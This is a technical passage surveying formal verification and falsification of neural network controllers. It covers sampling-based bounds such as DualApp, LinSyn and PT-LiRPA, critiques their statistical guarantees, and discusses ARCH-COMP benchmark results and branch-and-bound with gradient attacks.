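The choice of slope matters even more for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which has no exactly linear pieces. In *DualApp*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that earlier methods choose the tightest lines for the proved interval, although the neuron's values may cover only a small part of it. DualApp runs random inputs through the network to find a second, sampled interval for each neuron, which spans the values it took. It then tries the tangent line at the end of the sampled interval and accepts it only if it bounds the activation function on the whole proved interval.

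Suppose the proved interval is [−2, 2] and the samples fill [−1, 1]. One earlier rule uses the tangent at the proved upper end, z = 2, as the upper bound. This line equals 0.67 at z = 0, where the sigmoid is 0.5. The tangent at z = 1 equals 0.53 at z = 0 and still lies above the sigmoid everywhere on [−2, 2], so DualApp can use it. If the samples had reached only 0.5, the tangent at that point would pass below the sigmoid near z = −2, and DualApp would instead use a tangent that passes through the left endpoint of the curve.

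The fallback line for the upper bound has to pass through the sigmoid at the lower end of the proved interval. The printed formula uses the sampled lower end instead, which gives a line that falls below the sigmoid to the left of that point. This is probably a misprint, since the corresponding formula for the lower bound uses the proved end.

Wu and colleagues measured the largest perturbation ε for which each tool could certify an image classifier, averaged over 100 images per dataset, with 1,000 samples per image. Their headline improvement of 71 per cent is relative to RobustVerifier, usually the weakest of the four competing tools. Compared with the best competitor on each of 17 sigmoid networks, DualApp certified perturbations 0.2 to 4.2 per cent larger on fifteen networks and 19 per cent larger on one. On the remaining network, NeWise did better, certifying 0.1455 to DualApp's 0.1412.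 This may be because NeWise is provably the tightest method for networks whose outputs change monotonically with their inputs.

The extra time was sometimes large. On a four-layer convolutional network for handwritten digits, DualApp took 14.7 seconds, while the other tools took about one second. In a separate comparison, finding the inner interval by a gradient step instead of random sampling gave larger certified perturbations on all 16 networks but took longer.

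*LinSyn* (Paulsen and Wang, 2022) uses samples to construct bounds for activation functions that no expert has analysed by hand. One example is Swish, x·σ(x), on the interval [−1.5, 5.5]. The tool AutoLiRPA bounds σ(x) first and then its product with x, so it does not account for both factors depending on the same x. Its lower bound, −0.15x − 0.495, is about −1.3 at x = 5.5, where Swish is almost 5.5.

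LinSyn bounds the function as a whole. It evaluates the function at sample points and solves a linear program to find, among all lines that lie above those points, the one with the least volume beneath it. This line may still dip below the function between samples, so a local optimiser estimates the largest violation and LinSyn shifts the line to correct it. dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, then checks the inequality on the whole interval, and if the check fails, LinSyn adjusts the line again. If the function never exceeds the line by more than δ, raising the line by δ makes it sound. The same repair works if a small trained model proposes lines for all possible intervals in advance, provided that a rigorous optimiser bounds the largest violation over all of them.

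Paulsen and Wang report that their output bounds are often two to five times as tight as AutoLiRPA's, and that each pair of lines takes under a hundredth of a second. As with simulation-guided splitting, poor samples in LinSyn and DualApp can only slow the analysis or loosen the bounds, provided the check covers the full proved interval.

### Samples in place of proved intervals

PT-LiRPA, the method of Marzari and colleagues, runs n random inputs through the network, records the smallest and largest pre-activation value of every neuron, and uses these values as l and u in the linear relaxation. The backward pass stays the same. On the small network, this brings the interval for c close to its true range.

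| Method | Output range | Sound? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimisation | about [−33, 18.9] | yes |
| Interval arithmetic | [−56, 32] | yes |
| CROWN | [−42, 24.3] | yes |
| CROWN with sampled intervals | [−34.4, 24.2] | no |
| CROWN with sampled intervals and a statistical correction | [−34.9, 24.3] | no |
| Samples and correction, without CROWN | [−34.0, 18.8] | no |

The fourth row contains the exact range, but the method does not guarantee this. Sampled intervals always lie inside the true ones, so any error makes them too narrow, which is unsafe. The backward pass gives some protection because it takes the worst case of the final linear function over the whole input box, and the slack from that step can hide small errors in the intervals.

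The output bounds can be wrong if the samples misclassify a neuron. For example, with both inputs between 0 and 1, the neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99) is active only in a triangle at the corner (1, 1), with two sides of length 0.01 and an area of 0.00005. The probability that 10,000 uniform samples all miss this triangle is (1 − 0.00005)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. If they do, the largest sampled value of x₁ + x₂ − 1.99 is negative, and the relaxation replaces the neuron by zero. For a network with output 1 − 200·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99), the computed output is then always 1, although the true output at the corner is −1. Interval arithmetic already gives the exact range of x₁ + x₂ − 1.99, which is [−1.99, 0.01], so sampling only adds risk in this layer.

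### A guarantee for most inputs

Marzari and colleagues give two guarantees for PT-LiRPA. The first uses tolerance limits, which Samuel Wilks studied in the 1940s. A tolerance limit is a bound, computed from a sample, that covers at least a fraction R of a population with confidence ψ, and computing it doesn't require knowing the shape of the distribution. In PT-LiRPA, the population is the set of inputs, drawn uniformly, so with confidence ψ the linear bound on the output holds for at least a fraction R of the inputs.

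The failure above can occur even when this claim holds. A relaxation that omits the triangle is correct for 99.995 per cent of the unit square, so it satisfies the guarantee for R = 0.999, but it leads to the wrong conclusion about whether the output is always positive.

There is also an error in the formula. Marzari and colleagues give the confidence that the interval from the sampled minimum to the sampled maximum covers a fraction R as 1 − Rⁿ. That is the right formula for a one-sided limit, such as the maximum alone. Setting n = 1 shows that it fails for two sides: the minimum and maximum coincide, so the interval is a single point, yet for R = 0.5 the formula gives 50 per cent confidence. For a continuous distribution, the two-sided confidence is

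1 − nRⁿ⁻¹ + (n − 1)Rⁿ.

With R = 0.999, the one-sided formula requires 4,603 samples for 99 per cent confidence. The actual two-sided confidence with that many samples is 94.4 per cent, and raising it to 99 per cent takes about 6,640 samples.

A network has many neurons, and all their intervals must hold at once. For m neurons, Marzari and colleagues therefore divide the permitted fraction of failures by m and require, for each neuron,

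n ≥ ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m).

They write that 10,000 samples are enough for the small network with R = 0.999 and ψ = 0.99. But their formula requires about 31,000 samples per neuron for five neurons, counting the output, or about 24,000 if only the four hidden neurons are counted. The two-sided correction raises the five-neuron figure to about 42,000. With 10,000 samples per neuron, even the uncorrected formula gives a joint confidence of only 48 per cent.

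The required number of samples also grows quickly with the size of the network. For 1,000 neurons, the same R and ψ require about 11.5 million samples per neuron. The larger experiments use 350,000 samples and rely on the second guarantee instead.

### A correction meant to cover every input

To cover all inputs, Marzari and colleagues extend each sampled interval outwards, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest and smallest values in a sample. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the smallest and second smallest values of a neuron among the n samples. The corrected lower end is

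Y₁ − (Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where p is the permitted probability of error and a is an exponent estimated from the smallest values. If Y₁ and Y₂ are close together, the samples have probably come near the true minimum, so the correction is small. The upper end has a matching correction. With two ends for each of m neurons, the probability that any correction falls short is at most 2mp, which gives a confidence of 1 − 2mp that the final bound holds for every input.

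This depends on an assumption about the tail of the distribution. As t approaches zero, the fraction of inputs whose value lies within t of the minimum must shrink like a power of t, say t^α. The theorem describes the limit of infinitely many samples and gives no sample size after which the stated confidence holds. According to the summary of a later paper, *Estimation of the extreme value and the extreme points*, the original version, which Laurens de Haan proved in 1981, covers uniform sampling of a function with a single minimum point.

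The printed formula appears to contain a second mistake. *Confidence intervals for the minimum of a function using extreme value statistics* (de Carvalho, 2011) restates de Haan's result with the exponent −1/α, but PT-LiRPA has −a. The estimator for a converges to α, so the two formulas agree only if α is 1. Substituting the printed exponent into de Carvalho's limit gives an actual coverage of (1 − p)^(α²) instead of 1 − p. For p = 0.01, this is 96 per cent if α = 2 and 37 per cent if α = 10. If the software uses the printed formula, the stated confidence is too high whenever α is greater than 1.

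For a function of k variables, de Carvalho follows de Haan's advice and sets α = k/2. An MNIST image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so α would be 392. With p = 0.01, the correct formula would then subtract about 39,000 times the gap between the two smallest samples, whereas the printed formula would subtract a fiftieth of that gap. PT-LiRPA estimates the exponent from the data, so its corrections will differ from both figures, but the comparison shows how sensitive the method is to the exponent.

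Correct intervals can be very wide even in two dimensions. De Carvalho tested the Rastrigin function, a standard optimisation problem whose minimum is 0. With 10,000 samples, the smallest value found averaged 0.56, but the lower end of the 99 per cent interval averaged −34.6. For an overall confidence of 99 per cent, a network with 1,000 neurons would need a much smaller p, at most 0.000005 for each end of each neuron's interval.

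A more basic problem is that, with high-dimensional inputs, even the most extreme sample can be far from the true extreme. Suppose a first-layer neuron has 784 weights of equal size and each pixel varies uniformly within the same small range. The neuron's true minimum is about 48 standard deviations below its mean, because reaching it requires every pixel to take its worst value at once. The smallest of 350,000 random samples will be only about 4.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the sampled interval covers roughly a tenth of the true one. Marzari and colleagues report an average error of 8.3 per cent for the lower ends at this sample size, but this figure measures the size of their own correction relative to the smallest sample, not the distance to the true minimum.

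A correction based on the gap between samples can also be zero when it is most needed. Suppose a later neuron has the pre-activation value 1 − 200·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99). In the 61 per cent of cases where every sample misses the triangle, all sampled values are 1, so the gap and the correction are both zero. The theorem still holds in the limit, because enough samples would eventually reach the triangle, but in these cases 10,000 samples do not reveal it. The last row of the table above shows a milder failure, in which the corrected upper end for the output is 18.83 but the exact maximum is 132/7, or about 18.86. Marzari and colleagues acknowledge this underestimate and give it as a reason to keep the backward pass.

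### What the benchmarks show

On real networks, sampled intervals let PT-LiRPA certify perturbations 1.6 to 3.6 times as large as plain CROWN did, averaged over ten images per network. These results used 350,000 samples and had a stated confidence of 99 per cent. Compared with later versions of CROWN, which have tighter proved intervals, the ratio on one MNIST network was still at least 1.5, though it shrank as the proved intervals tightened.

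Marzari and colleagues also compare PT-LiRPA with two other probabilistic methods. PROVEN, which combines linear bounds with probability inequalities, certified almost the same perturbation as PT-LiRPA on the smallest network (0.0556 against 0.0558), but less than a third as much on a five-layer network for colour images. Randomised smoothing certified a larger perturbation than PT-LiRPA on a seven-layer network (0.0063 against 0.0047). These last two figures are not quite comparable, because smoothing certifies a different classifier, which averages its predictions over noisy copies of the image.

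A larger certified perturbation is an improvement only if the network is robust to it, and this comparison does not include the exact limits needed to check that. Marzari and colleagues did compute the exact ranges of all ten outputs for one image and one MNIST network. PT-LiRPA's bounds contained all ten ranges and were tighter than the sound method's. For the first output, the exact range was [−17.26, −15.49], PT-LiRPA gave [−17.44, −15.38], and the sound method gave [−17.77, −15.20]. This is encouraging, but one image is not enough to establish a 99 per cent success rate.

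They also added sampled intervals to α,β-CROWN, a sound verifier that combines optimised slopes with branch and bound, and ran it on problems from a yearly competition for neural network verifiers.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: safe / unsafe / unknown | Time (s) | With PT-LiRPA: safe / unsafe / unknown | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, 45 networks | 42 / 3 / 0 | 26 | 42 / 3 / 0 | 16 |
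| Two-level lattice networks, 32 problems | 15 / 17 / 0 | 90 | 15 / 17 / 0 | 92 |
| Images with distorted brightness, 72 problems | 69 / 1 / 2 | 1,554 | 71 / 1 / 0 | 409 |
| Larger image networks, 24 problems | 15 / 3 / 6 | 1,430 | 21 / 3 / 0 | 426 |

Where the sound verifier decided every problem, its totals match those of the sampling-based method. Sampling adds eight "safe" verdicts and greatly shortens running times on the two image benchmarks. We can't tell from these experiments whether the eight verdicts are correct, because the sound verifier could not decide those problems.

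Another reason to doubt the stated final confidence of 1 − 2mp is that the algorithm draws new samples for every subproblem that branch and bound creates. If it examines K subproblems, adding up their failure probabilities gives a confidence of only 1 − 2mKp.

### Reusing the bounds at every control step

All three studies verify a network on its own. In a control loop, the analysis has to bound the network at every step, starting from the previous step's enclosure. Bounds from DualApp or LinSyn can be used there without changing the soundness argument. Small improvements may also matter more in a loop. If every step produced an enclosure 3 per cent narrower, and these reductions compounded, the enclosure after 50 steps would be about a fifth as wide as it would be without them.

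With sampled intervals, the risks add up. If each call to the bounding routine is wrong with probability at most 1 per cent, the guaranteed confidence falls to 50 per cent over 50 steps with one cell per step. With two or more cells per step, adding the risks this way gives no guarantee. To keep the total confidence at 99 per cent for 50 steps, one cell and 1,000 neurons, p has to be at most one in ten million. The corrections then become very large, unless the samples happen to have almost no gap at the extremes.

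The guarantee for a fraction R of inputs carries over even less well, because it applies to points drawn uniformly from the current enclosure, and the system does not visit the enclosure uniformly. In the running example, the naive enclosure after ten steps is [−5, 1], but all the true states lie between 0 and about 0.001, which is 0.016 per cent of the enclosure. A bound that holds for 99.9 per cent of the enclosure could therefore be wrong for every state the system can reach.

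If the computed set omits a reachable state at one step, the next step samples from a set that is already too small, and a sound bounding routine used later cannot restore the missing trajectory. Sampled intervals can still help when the verdict on the loop must be sound, if the tool relies on them only to choose the slopes and uses proven bounds for l and u.

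## Searching for a violation before attempting a proof

If the controller is unsafe, no proof of safety exists, and a verifier that only refines its enclosures with tighter bounds and smaller cells will run until it times out and return "unknown". It therefore makes sense to search first for a trajectory that violates the specification. This search is called falsification and is usually done by simulation. A single counterexample refutes the safety claim and shows where the controller fails, which a loose enclosure does not.

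### Measuring how close a run comes to a violation

A yes-or-no verdict gives a search little to go on, because all safe runs look alike. Falsification tools therefore compute a number, the robustness ρ, which is negative if the run violates the specification. A small positive value means that the run came close. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it for signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time:

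- For "v is below d" at time t, ρ = d − v(t).
- For "not A", ρ is minus the robustness of A.
- For "A and B", ρ is the smaller of the two values, and for "A or B" the larger.
- For "always A" during an interval, ρ is the minimum over that interval, and for "eventually A" the maximum.

In the cruise-control benchmark, ρ is the smallest value of the gap minus the required distance during the five seconds. If the gap starts at 79 and the follower's speed at 30.2, this difference is initially 79 − (10 + 1.4 × 30.2) ≈ 26.7, so ρ is at most that.

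Falsification then means minimising ρ over the initial states. In the running example, where x⁺ = 0.5x on [0, 1], the requirement x⁺ ≤ 0.4 has robustness 0.4 − 0.5x. Runs from 0.5 and 0.7 are both safe, but robustness falls from 0.15 to 0.05, so the search should move towards larger x, where it finds violations beyond x = 0.8.

Robustness can also mislead a search if the specification mixes units. *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest falsification contest, in which one requirement is that a car's speed must stay below 35 for the first four seconds if its engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds. The requirement's robustness, ρ, is the larger of two numbers, the peak engine speed minus 3,000 and 35 minus the peak car speed. For a run that peaks at 3,400 revolutions per minute and a car speed of 30, these are 400 and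 5, so ρ = 400. Small changes in car speed have no effect on ρ until the engine's peak comes down to about 3,005. ForeSee, one of the tools in the contest, avoids this problem by using a tree search to decide which part of the formula to minimise.

### Choosing the next run

The simplest method draws initial states and inputs uniformly at random. Optimisers use the robustness ρ of earlier runs to choose the next one. Simulated annealing makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse run so that it can escape a local minimum. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the robustness values so far and simulates where the fitted model predicts a low value or is very uncertain. Neither method needs derivatives, but if the plant model and the network are differentiable, a gradient method can step in the direction in which ρ falls fastest.

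Surrogate-assisted methods use the simulations to fit a model that takes less computation to run, then search that model for a violation. FReaK, for example, fits a model that is linear in transformed coordinates, computes its reachable set and finds the trajectory in that set with the lowest robustness. It then simulates the original system with the same initial state and inputs. If no violation occurs, it adds the new run to its data and refits the model.

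In the 2025 contest, each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, with a nominal limit of 1,500 simulations per attempt. When the input signals had a fixed format, random sampling never pushed a car's speed above 120 within 20 seconds, while FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts, with 4.5 simulations on average. For a neural network that controls a levitating magnet, random sampling needed 277 simulations on average and FReaK needed 37. But a clever search doesn't help when violations are common. On a requirement about staying in third gear, random sampling needed only 1.5 simulations on average and FReaK needed 3.9.

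Simulation counts exclude the time a tool spends fitting and optimising its surrogate. They also exclude human effort, such as that of ATheNA's developers, who reverse-engineered the models and then wrote search hints for each requirement. Khandait and colleagues do not name a winner.

### When a simulated violation is a real one

A simulator that advances in finite steps can produce a violation that the model does not have. For example, a point moving around a circle of radius 1, with x changing at rate y and y at rate −x, always stays at distance 1 from the centre. Euler's method, the simplest integration scheme, moves the point in a straight line along its current velocity at each step. With a step of h, this multiplies the distance from the centre by √(1 + h²). For h = 0.1, the simulated distance after ten seconds is 1.64, so a requirement that the distance stay below 1.2 would appear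 to be violated.

Smaller steps and better integrators reduce the numerical integration error, but a narrow violation in simulation proves nothing without a bound on that error. Controllers that switch between commands can be sensitive even to rounding. In the competition's aircraft benchmark, the controller issues whichever of nine instructions has the highest score. If the top two scores are nearly equal, a rounding error can change the instruction and therefore the rest of the flight.

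A validated simulation applies reachability analysis to a single initial state and encloses the trajectory together with all integration and rounding errors. Since the initial set has no width, the enclosure usually stays thin. If the whole enclosure lies in the unsafe region at some moment, so does the model's true trajectory, which proves the violation. If only part of the enclosure is unsafe, the run is inconclusive. The same kind of over-approximation can also prove safety when it lies entirely outside the unsafe region.

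The tools in the neural network control category of ARCH-COMP search for violations in different ways. CORA validates any random run that violates the specification and attempts a proof if none does. JuliaReach's developers choose an initial point and run a validated simulation from there. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the same procedures for the previous year's competition. CROWN-Reach has a sampling-based falsifier, but Sasaki and colleagues mention no validation of the runs it finds. Any lack of validation probably made no difference in 2026, because CORA refuted the same seven instances.

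Other people should also be able to reproduce a counterexample. In the falsification contest, an independent program replays the inputs that each team submits. It rejected some inputs because the throttle angle had to be below 61.2 degrees and the submitted files listed it as exactly 61.2. The real values were slightly lower, but the file format had rounded them up.

### What the tools refuted and proved in 2026

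The table gives times in seconds. A question mark means the tool returned "unknown", and a dash means Sasaki and colleagues list no result.

| Benchmark | Outcome | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | refuted | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | refuted | 5.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Aircraft descending at 22.5 ft/s, worst acceleration | refuted | 0.06 | 0.20 | – |
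| Aircraft descending at 22.5 ft/s, middle acceleration | proved | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.001 |
| Cruise control | proved | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight, stay in a box | proved | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Cart with rotating weight, reach a goal (two controllers) | proved | 2.4 and 4.7 | 5.9 and 7.1 | 0.1 and 0.1 |
| Unicycle | proved | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | proved | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
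| Attitude control | proved | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Robot navigation, "robust" controller | proved | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | proved | 412 | 135 | – |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | proved | ? (5.6) | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | proved | 33 | 3,466 | ? (9.5) |
| Spacecraft docking | open | ? (95) | – | ? (7.5) |
| Pole on a cart | open | ? | ? (6.5) | – |

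CORA proved the last benchmark in 227 seconds. Its developers had first shrunk the initial set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which left 2.6 per cent of its volume.

Every refutation took less than seven seconds, while some proofs took minutes and one took almost an hour. Searching first therefore adds little time, at least on these benchmarks. The violations were also easy to find. JuliaReach started from the highest value of every coordinate and found a violation within 0.7 seconds of simulated time for the airplane and 0.36 seconds for the double pendulum. CROWN-Reach started from the same point for the pendulum. These results are weak evidence of how well the tools would find a rare violation.

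The aircraft benchmark shows that a simplification can limit what a proof covers without invalidating a refutation. The specification covers every acceleration that the pilot may choose, but the tools fixed a rule for choosing one. With an initial descent of 22.5 feet per second, all three tools proved safety for a pilot who always picks the middle value. That proof does not cover other pilots. CORA and CROWN-Reach also found a violation for a pilot who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together. Since the specification allows this behaviour, the violation refutes the full claim. In the remaining aircraft instances, faster descents led to violations under either rule, and the slowest, at 19.5 feet per second, was safe under both.

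The results table for the fourth tool, immrax, lists attitude control as "falsified", but according to the accompanying text, immrax verified the benchmark, and no violating run appears. The other three tools proved the property, so the table entry may be an error.

### Using reachable sets to narrow the search

If reachability analysis proves that part of the initial set is safe, the search can skip that part. In the running example with the requirement x⁺ ≤ 0.4, four equal cells have upper bounds of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. The first two cells are safe because their bounds are below 0.4. Violations start from 20 per cent of the initial set, which is 40 per cent of the remaining two cells, so a random run from those cells is twice as likely to find a violation as one from the whole set.

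Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, apply this idea to controllers written as ordinary code, with a neural network as the model of the plant. A program with k branches can follow kᴴ different paths over H control steps. For their engine controller, with four branches and ten steps, that makes about a million. RampoNN proceeds as follows:

1. For each branch, a solver finds the range of commands that the branch can produce.
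2. Starting with short sequences of branches, the tool bounds the reachable states and then the robustness of all runs that follow the sequence.
3. If the lower bound on robustness is positive, the tool discards the sequence and all its continuations.
4. If the bounds include zero, it extends the sequence by one more step.
5. S-TaLiRo, an optimisation-based falsifier, searches the full sequences that remain.

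If the bounds are sound, discarding a sequence cannot cause the search to miss a violation. Soundness requires a valid bound on the difference between the plant and its network model, which Tsujio and colleagues assume is available.

The bounds must also be tight enough to discard anything. RampoNN uses networks whose activation functions are polynomials in Bernstein form, because the smallest and largest coefficients of such a polynomial bound its values. For the largest engine model, the computed set is 20 times as large as a sampled one. Tsujio and colleagues write that it is 19 per cent larger, but their table gives 1,901 per cent, which matches the volumes listed there. The set computed for a ReLU network of the same width and depth was about 18,700 times as large as the sampled one, so the Bernstein network's bounds are much tighter but still far from exact.

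RampoNN found violations up to 98 per cent faster than the methods it was compared with. Within a three-hour limit, S-TaLiRo on its own found none of the violations deep in the tree, and a version of RampoNN with ReLU networks found none at all. In a demonstration, a programmer repaired the engine controller twice in response to counterexamples. Tsujio and colleagues describe all paths of the final version as safe, but they also mention a few uncertain paths on which the falsifier found no violation, which does not prove those paths safe.

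Akinwande and colleagues designed FABRIC to produce proofs, but it also shows how reachable sets can direct sampling. It computes forward over-approximations from the initial set for most of the horizon and backward sets for the last few steps. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe states, it over-approximates the set of states that may reach them and checks that the forward set does not intersect this over-approximation. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it computes an under-approximation, a set of states that all certainly reach the goal, and checks that the forward set lies inside it.

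Samples help find this inner set. The most successful variant first computes an outer box that contains every state that may reach the goal. It samples points in that box, keeps those that provably reach the goal, and fits a smaller box inside their convex hull. A sound forward computation must then confirm that every state in the smaller box reaches the goal. An earlier method, BURNS, sampled the entire state space and could not find a usable inner set for the six-dimensional attitude benchmark with up to 50 million samples. Sampling only from the outer box succeeded, although it took about an hour and a half.

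The combined strategy proved the two properties of the largest unicycle controller in 385 and 409 seconds, while forward analysis needed 2,928 seconds for both together. The combined strategy was several times slower than forward analysis on the cart benchmark and took about twice as long in total on attitude control. Akinwande and colleagues do not use the backward sets for falsification, but these sets would be a natural place to look for counterexamples, because any initial state that leads to a violation must lie in the over-approximation of the states that may become unsafe.

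### Attacking a network fitted to the system

FlexiFal, a tool by Kundu and colleagues, applies attacks designed for neural networks to systems that are not neural networks. It simulates the system many times and trains a network to predict the state from the initial state, the input signal and the time. A gradient attack or a network verifier then looks for an input that makes the network predict an unsafe state. FlexiFal replays this input on the original simulator. If this run is safe, it excludes the input and searches again.

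Because each candidate violation is replayed in the simulator, only the simulator's numerical errors can produce a false counterexample. Errors in the fitted network can still waste time or cause the search to miss a violation. Using the network to prove safety would be much harder, because that requires a bound on its error everywhere.

This approach refuted 14 of 37 benchmark instances and does not support the requirements in another 13. A second method in the same tool refuted 33. It fits a decision tree that predicts robustness, follows the branches to the region with the lowest predicted value, and runs random simulations there. Training the tree took seconds, while training the networks took 0.1 to 4.3 hours.

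In one instance, a line of cars must not collide. None of 2,000 random simulations produced a collision, but both methods found one in all ten attempts, in under two seconds. That time excludes the half hour needed to train the network.

### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose that a run from a randomly drawn initial state violates the specification with probability p. The probability that N independent runs all succeed is

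(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ e^(−pN).

If p is greater than ln(1/δ)/N, this probability is less than δ. After N runs without a failure, we can therefore say with confidence 1 − δ that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

For N = 3,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.996/3,000, or about 0.001. It does not depend on network size or the number of state variables. But a bound of one in a million would require about three million runs.

The bound limits how common violations are under the sampling distribution, but it cannot rule them out. For the line of cars, 2,000 safe runs give p ≤ 0.0015 with 95 per cent confidence, which is compatible with the collisions that FlexiFal found. When CORA returns "unknown" for spacecraft docking, its random runs support at most a bound of this kind.

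A failed search by an optimiser does not give even this statistical bound, because each run depends on the earlier ones. Suppose the robustness on [0, 1] decreases towards a positive local minimum at x = 0 but is negative between 0.6 and 0.9. A descent that starts at 0.3 could evaluate 3,000 points without leaving [0, 0.3]. The formula would then put the violating share below 0.1 per cent, when it is 30 per cent. Only the independent random runs made before the optimisation count towards the bound. If there are 100 of them, the bound is 3 per cent, however many optimised runs follow.

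Part-X, another tool in the 2025 contest, is meant to provide a statistical bound for a guided search. It divides the input space into regions and fits a statistical model of the robustness in each. The bound depends on how well these models fit, and some of the published values look wrong. For example, one requirement is that a car must stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. With the fixed input format, Part-X found violations in all ten attempts, but its 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of violating inputs was zero. Random sampling also found a violation in every attempt, after 74 simulations on average, which suggests a share of about 1.4 per cent.

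## Attacks and samples as bounds inside branch and bound

Branch and bound combines proof attempts and the search for violations in one procedure. It splits the verification problem into pieces, tries to prove each one, and looks for violations in the pieces it fails to prove.

### Two bounds on the smallest margin

Let the safety margin m(x) be the robustness of the run that starts at x, which is negative if the run violates the specification. The controller is safe if the minimum of m over the initial set is positive. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) add layers to the network so that it outputs the margin. If a weighted sum of the outputs must exceed b, a final layer computes that sum minus b. If the specification joins several requirements with "and" or "or", extra layers can compute the minimum of their margins for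 "and" and the maximum for "or".

The margin at any concrete initial state is an upper bound on the minimum margin, called a primal bound. A relaxation, such as interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation, gives a lower bound on the minimum, called a dual bound.

In the running example, x⁺ = x − 0.5·ReLU(x) with x in [0, 1], suppose x⁺ must stay below 0.8, so the margin is 0.8 − x⁺. The run from x = 1 ends at 0.5, so the primal bound is 0.3. Interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of 1 on x⁺, so the dual bound is −0.2. The minimum margin lies between −0.2 and 0.3, and its sign is still unknown. Bisecting the initial set gives dual bounds of 0.3 for [0, 0.5] and 0.05 for [0.5, 1]. Both are positive, so the property holds. If the threshold were 0.45, the run from x = 1 would have a margin of −0.05 and would refute the property before any splitting.

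The gap between the bounds measures how much is undecided, but not how much of that is due to a loose relaxation or a poor sample. Before the split, the gap is 0.5, all of it from the loose relaxation, because the sample x = 1 is the worst initial state. If the only sample were x = 0, the primal bound would be 0.8 and the gap would be 1.0, half of it due to the poor sample.

### The loop

Branch and bound keeps a list of open subproblems, which at first contains only the original problem:

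1. Take a subproblem off the list and compute its dual bound. If the bound is positive, the property holds there, so discard the subproblem.
2. Otherwise, attack it by computing the margin at one or more concrete points. If any margin is negative, stop and report the counterexample.
3. If the attack fails, branch by splitting the subproblem in two, and put both parts on the list.
4. If the list is empty, the property holds everywhere.

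The split can divide the input set, as in simulation-guided splitting, or it can divide the cases of a neuron. Bunel and colleagues' toy network shows the difference. Its two inputs range over [−2, 2], its hidden neurons are a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and its output −a − b must stay above −5. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron by 4 and the output by −8, which gives a dual bound of −3 on the margin. Halving the range of x₁ improves this only to −1. Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ works better, because one neuron is zero in each half. The output is then at least −4, so the margin is at least 1. (Linear bounds prove this small example without any split.)

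An image has hundreds or thousands of input dimensions, which makes splitting them impractical, so *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) splits only neurons. Controllers often have just a few inputs, and for them it can be better to split the input set. Splitting neurons does, in theory, guarantee that the loop finishes, because a ReLU network has finitely many of them. Once every neuron is fixed as active or inactive, the network is linear on each piece and a solver can find the exact minimum. However, K neurons can produce up to 2ᴷ pieces.

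Smooth activation functions never become exactly linear. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, split a neuron's range at the point that makes the relaxations on both sides tightest, and compute these points in advance. On a network with four layers of 100 sine neurons, their method raised the share of proved instances from 4 to 60 per cent. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

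### Finding a point with a low margin

The usual attack is projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the set and repeats the update

x ← Π(x − η·∇m(x)),

where ∇m is the gradient of the margin, η is the step size and Π moves a point that has left the set to the nearest point inside it. For a box, Π just clips each coordinate to its range. A common variant uses only the sign of each gradient component, so every coordinate moves by η. In the running example, the margin falls as x grows. Starting from 0.4 with η = 0.25, this variant moves to 0.65, then 0.9, then 1.15, which Π clips to 1. Tools usually restart the attack from several points because it can get stuck in a local minimum. In a control loop, the chain rule carries the gradient back through every time step to the initial state.

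A gradient attack also fails where the margin is flat. For example, the earlier network has output 1 − 200·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.99), which must stay positive. The gradient is zero outside a small triangle at the corner (1, 1), so an attack that starts outside the triangle never moves. The relaxation can still locate the violation. It replaces the ReLU with its upper line, which gives the lower bound 1 − x₁ − x₂. This bound is smallest at (1, 1), where the network's actual output is −1.

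The worst point of the relaxed problem is therefore a useful candidate, and finding it takes almost no extra computation once the tool has computed the bound. If the real network is safe there, as it often is, the candidate is a "spurious" counterexample and the subproblem needs another split. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) evaluates only the centre of each cell, though it mentions gradient descent as an alternative.

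### What a primal bound can do

A negative primal bound refutes the property and ends the search. A positive one limits how much a tighter relaxation could gain. If the primal bound is 0.3 and the dual bound is −0.2, no relaxation can raise the dual bound by more than 0.5. A small positive primal bound suggests that the proof will be difficult. With a threshold of 0.51 in the running example, the run from x = 1 has a margin of only 0.01, and the cell next to x = 1 must be narrower than 0.02 before its dual bound turns positive. That takes six bisections, whereas a threshold of 0.8 takes one. The spacecraft docking benchmark has a margin of at most 0.007, which probably makes its proof difficult for a similar reason.

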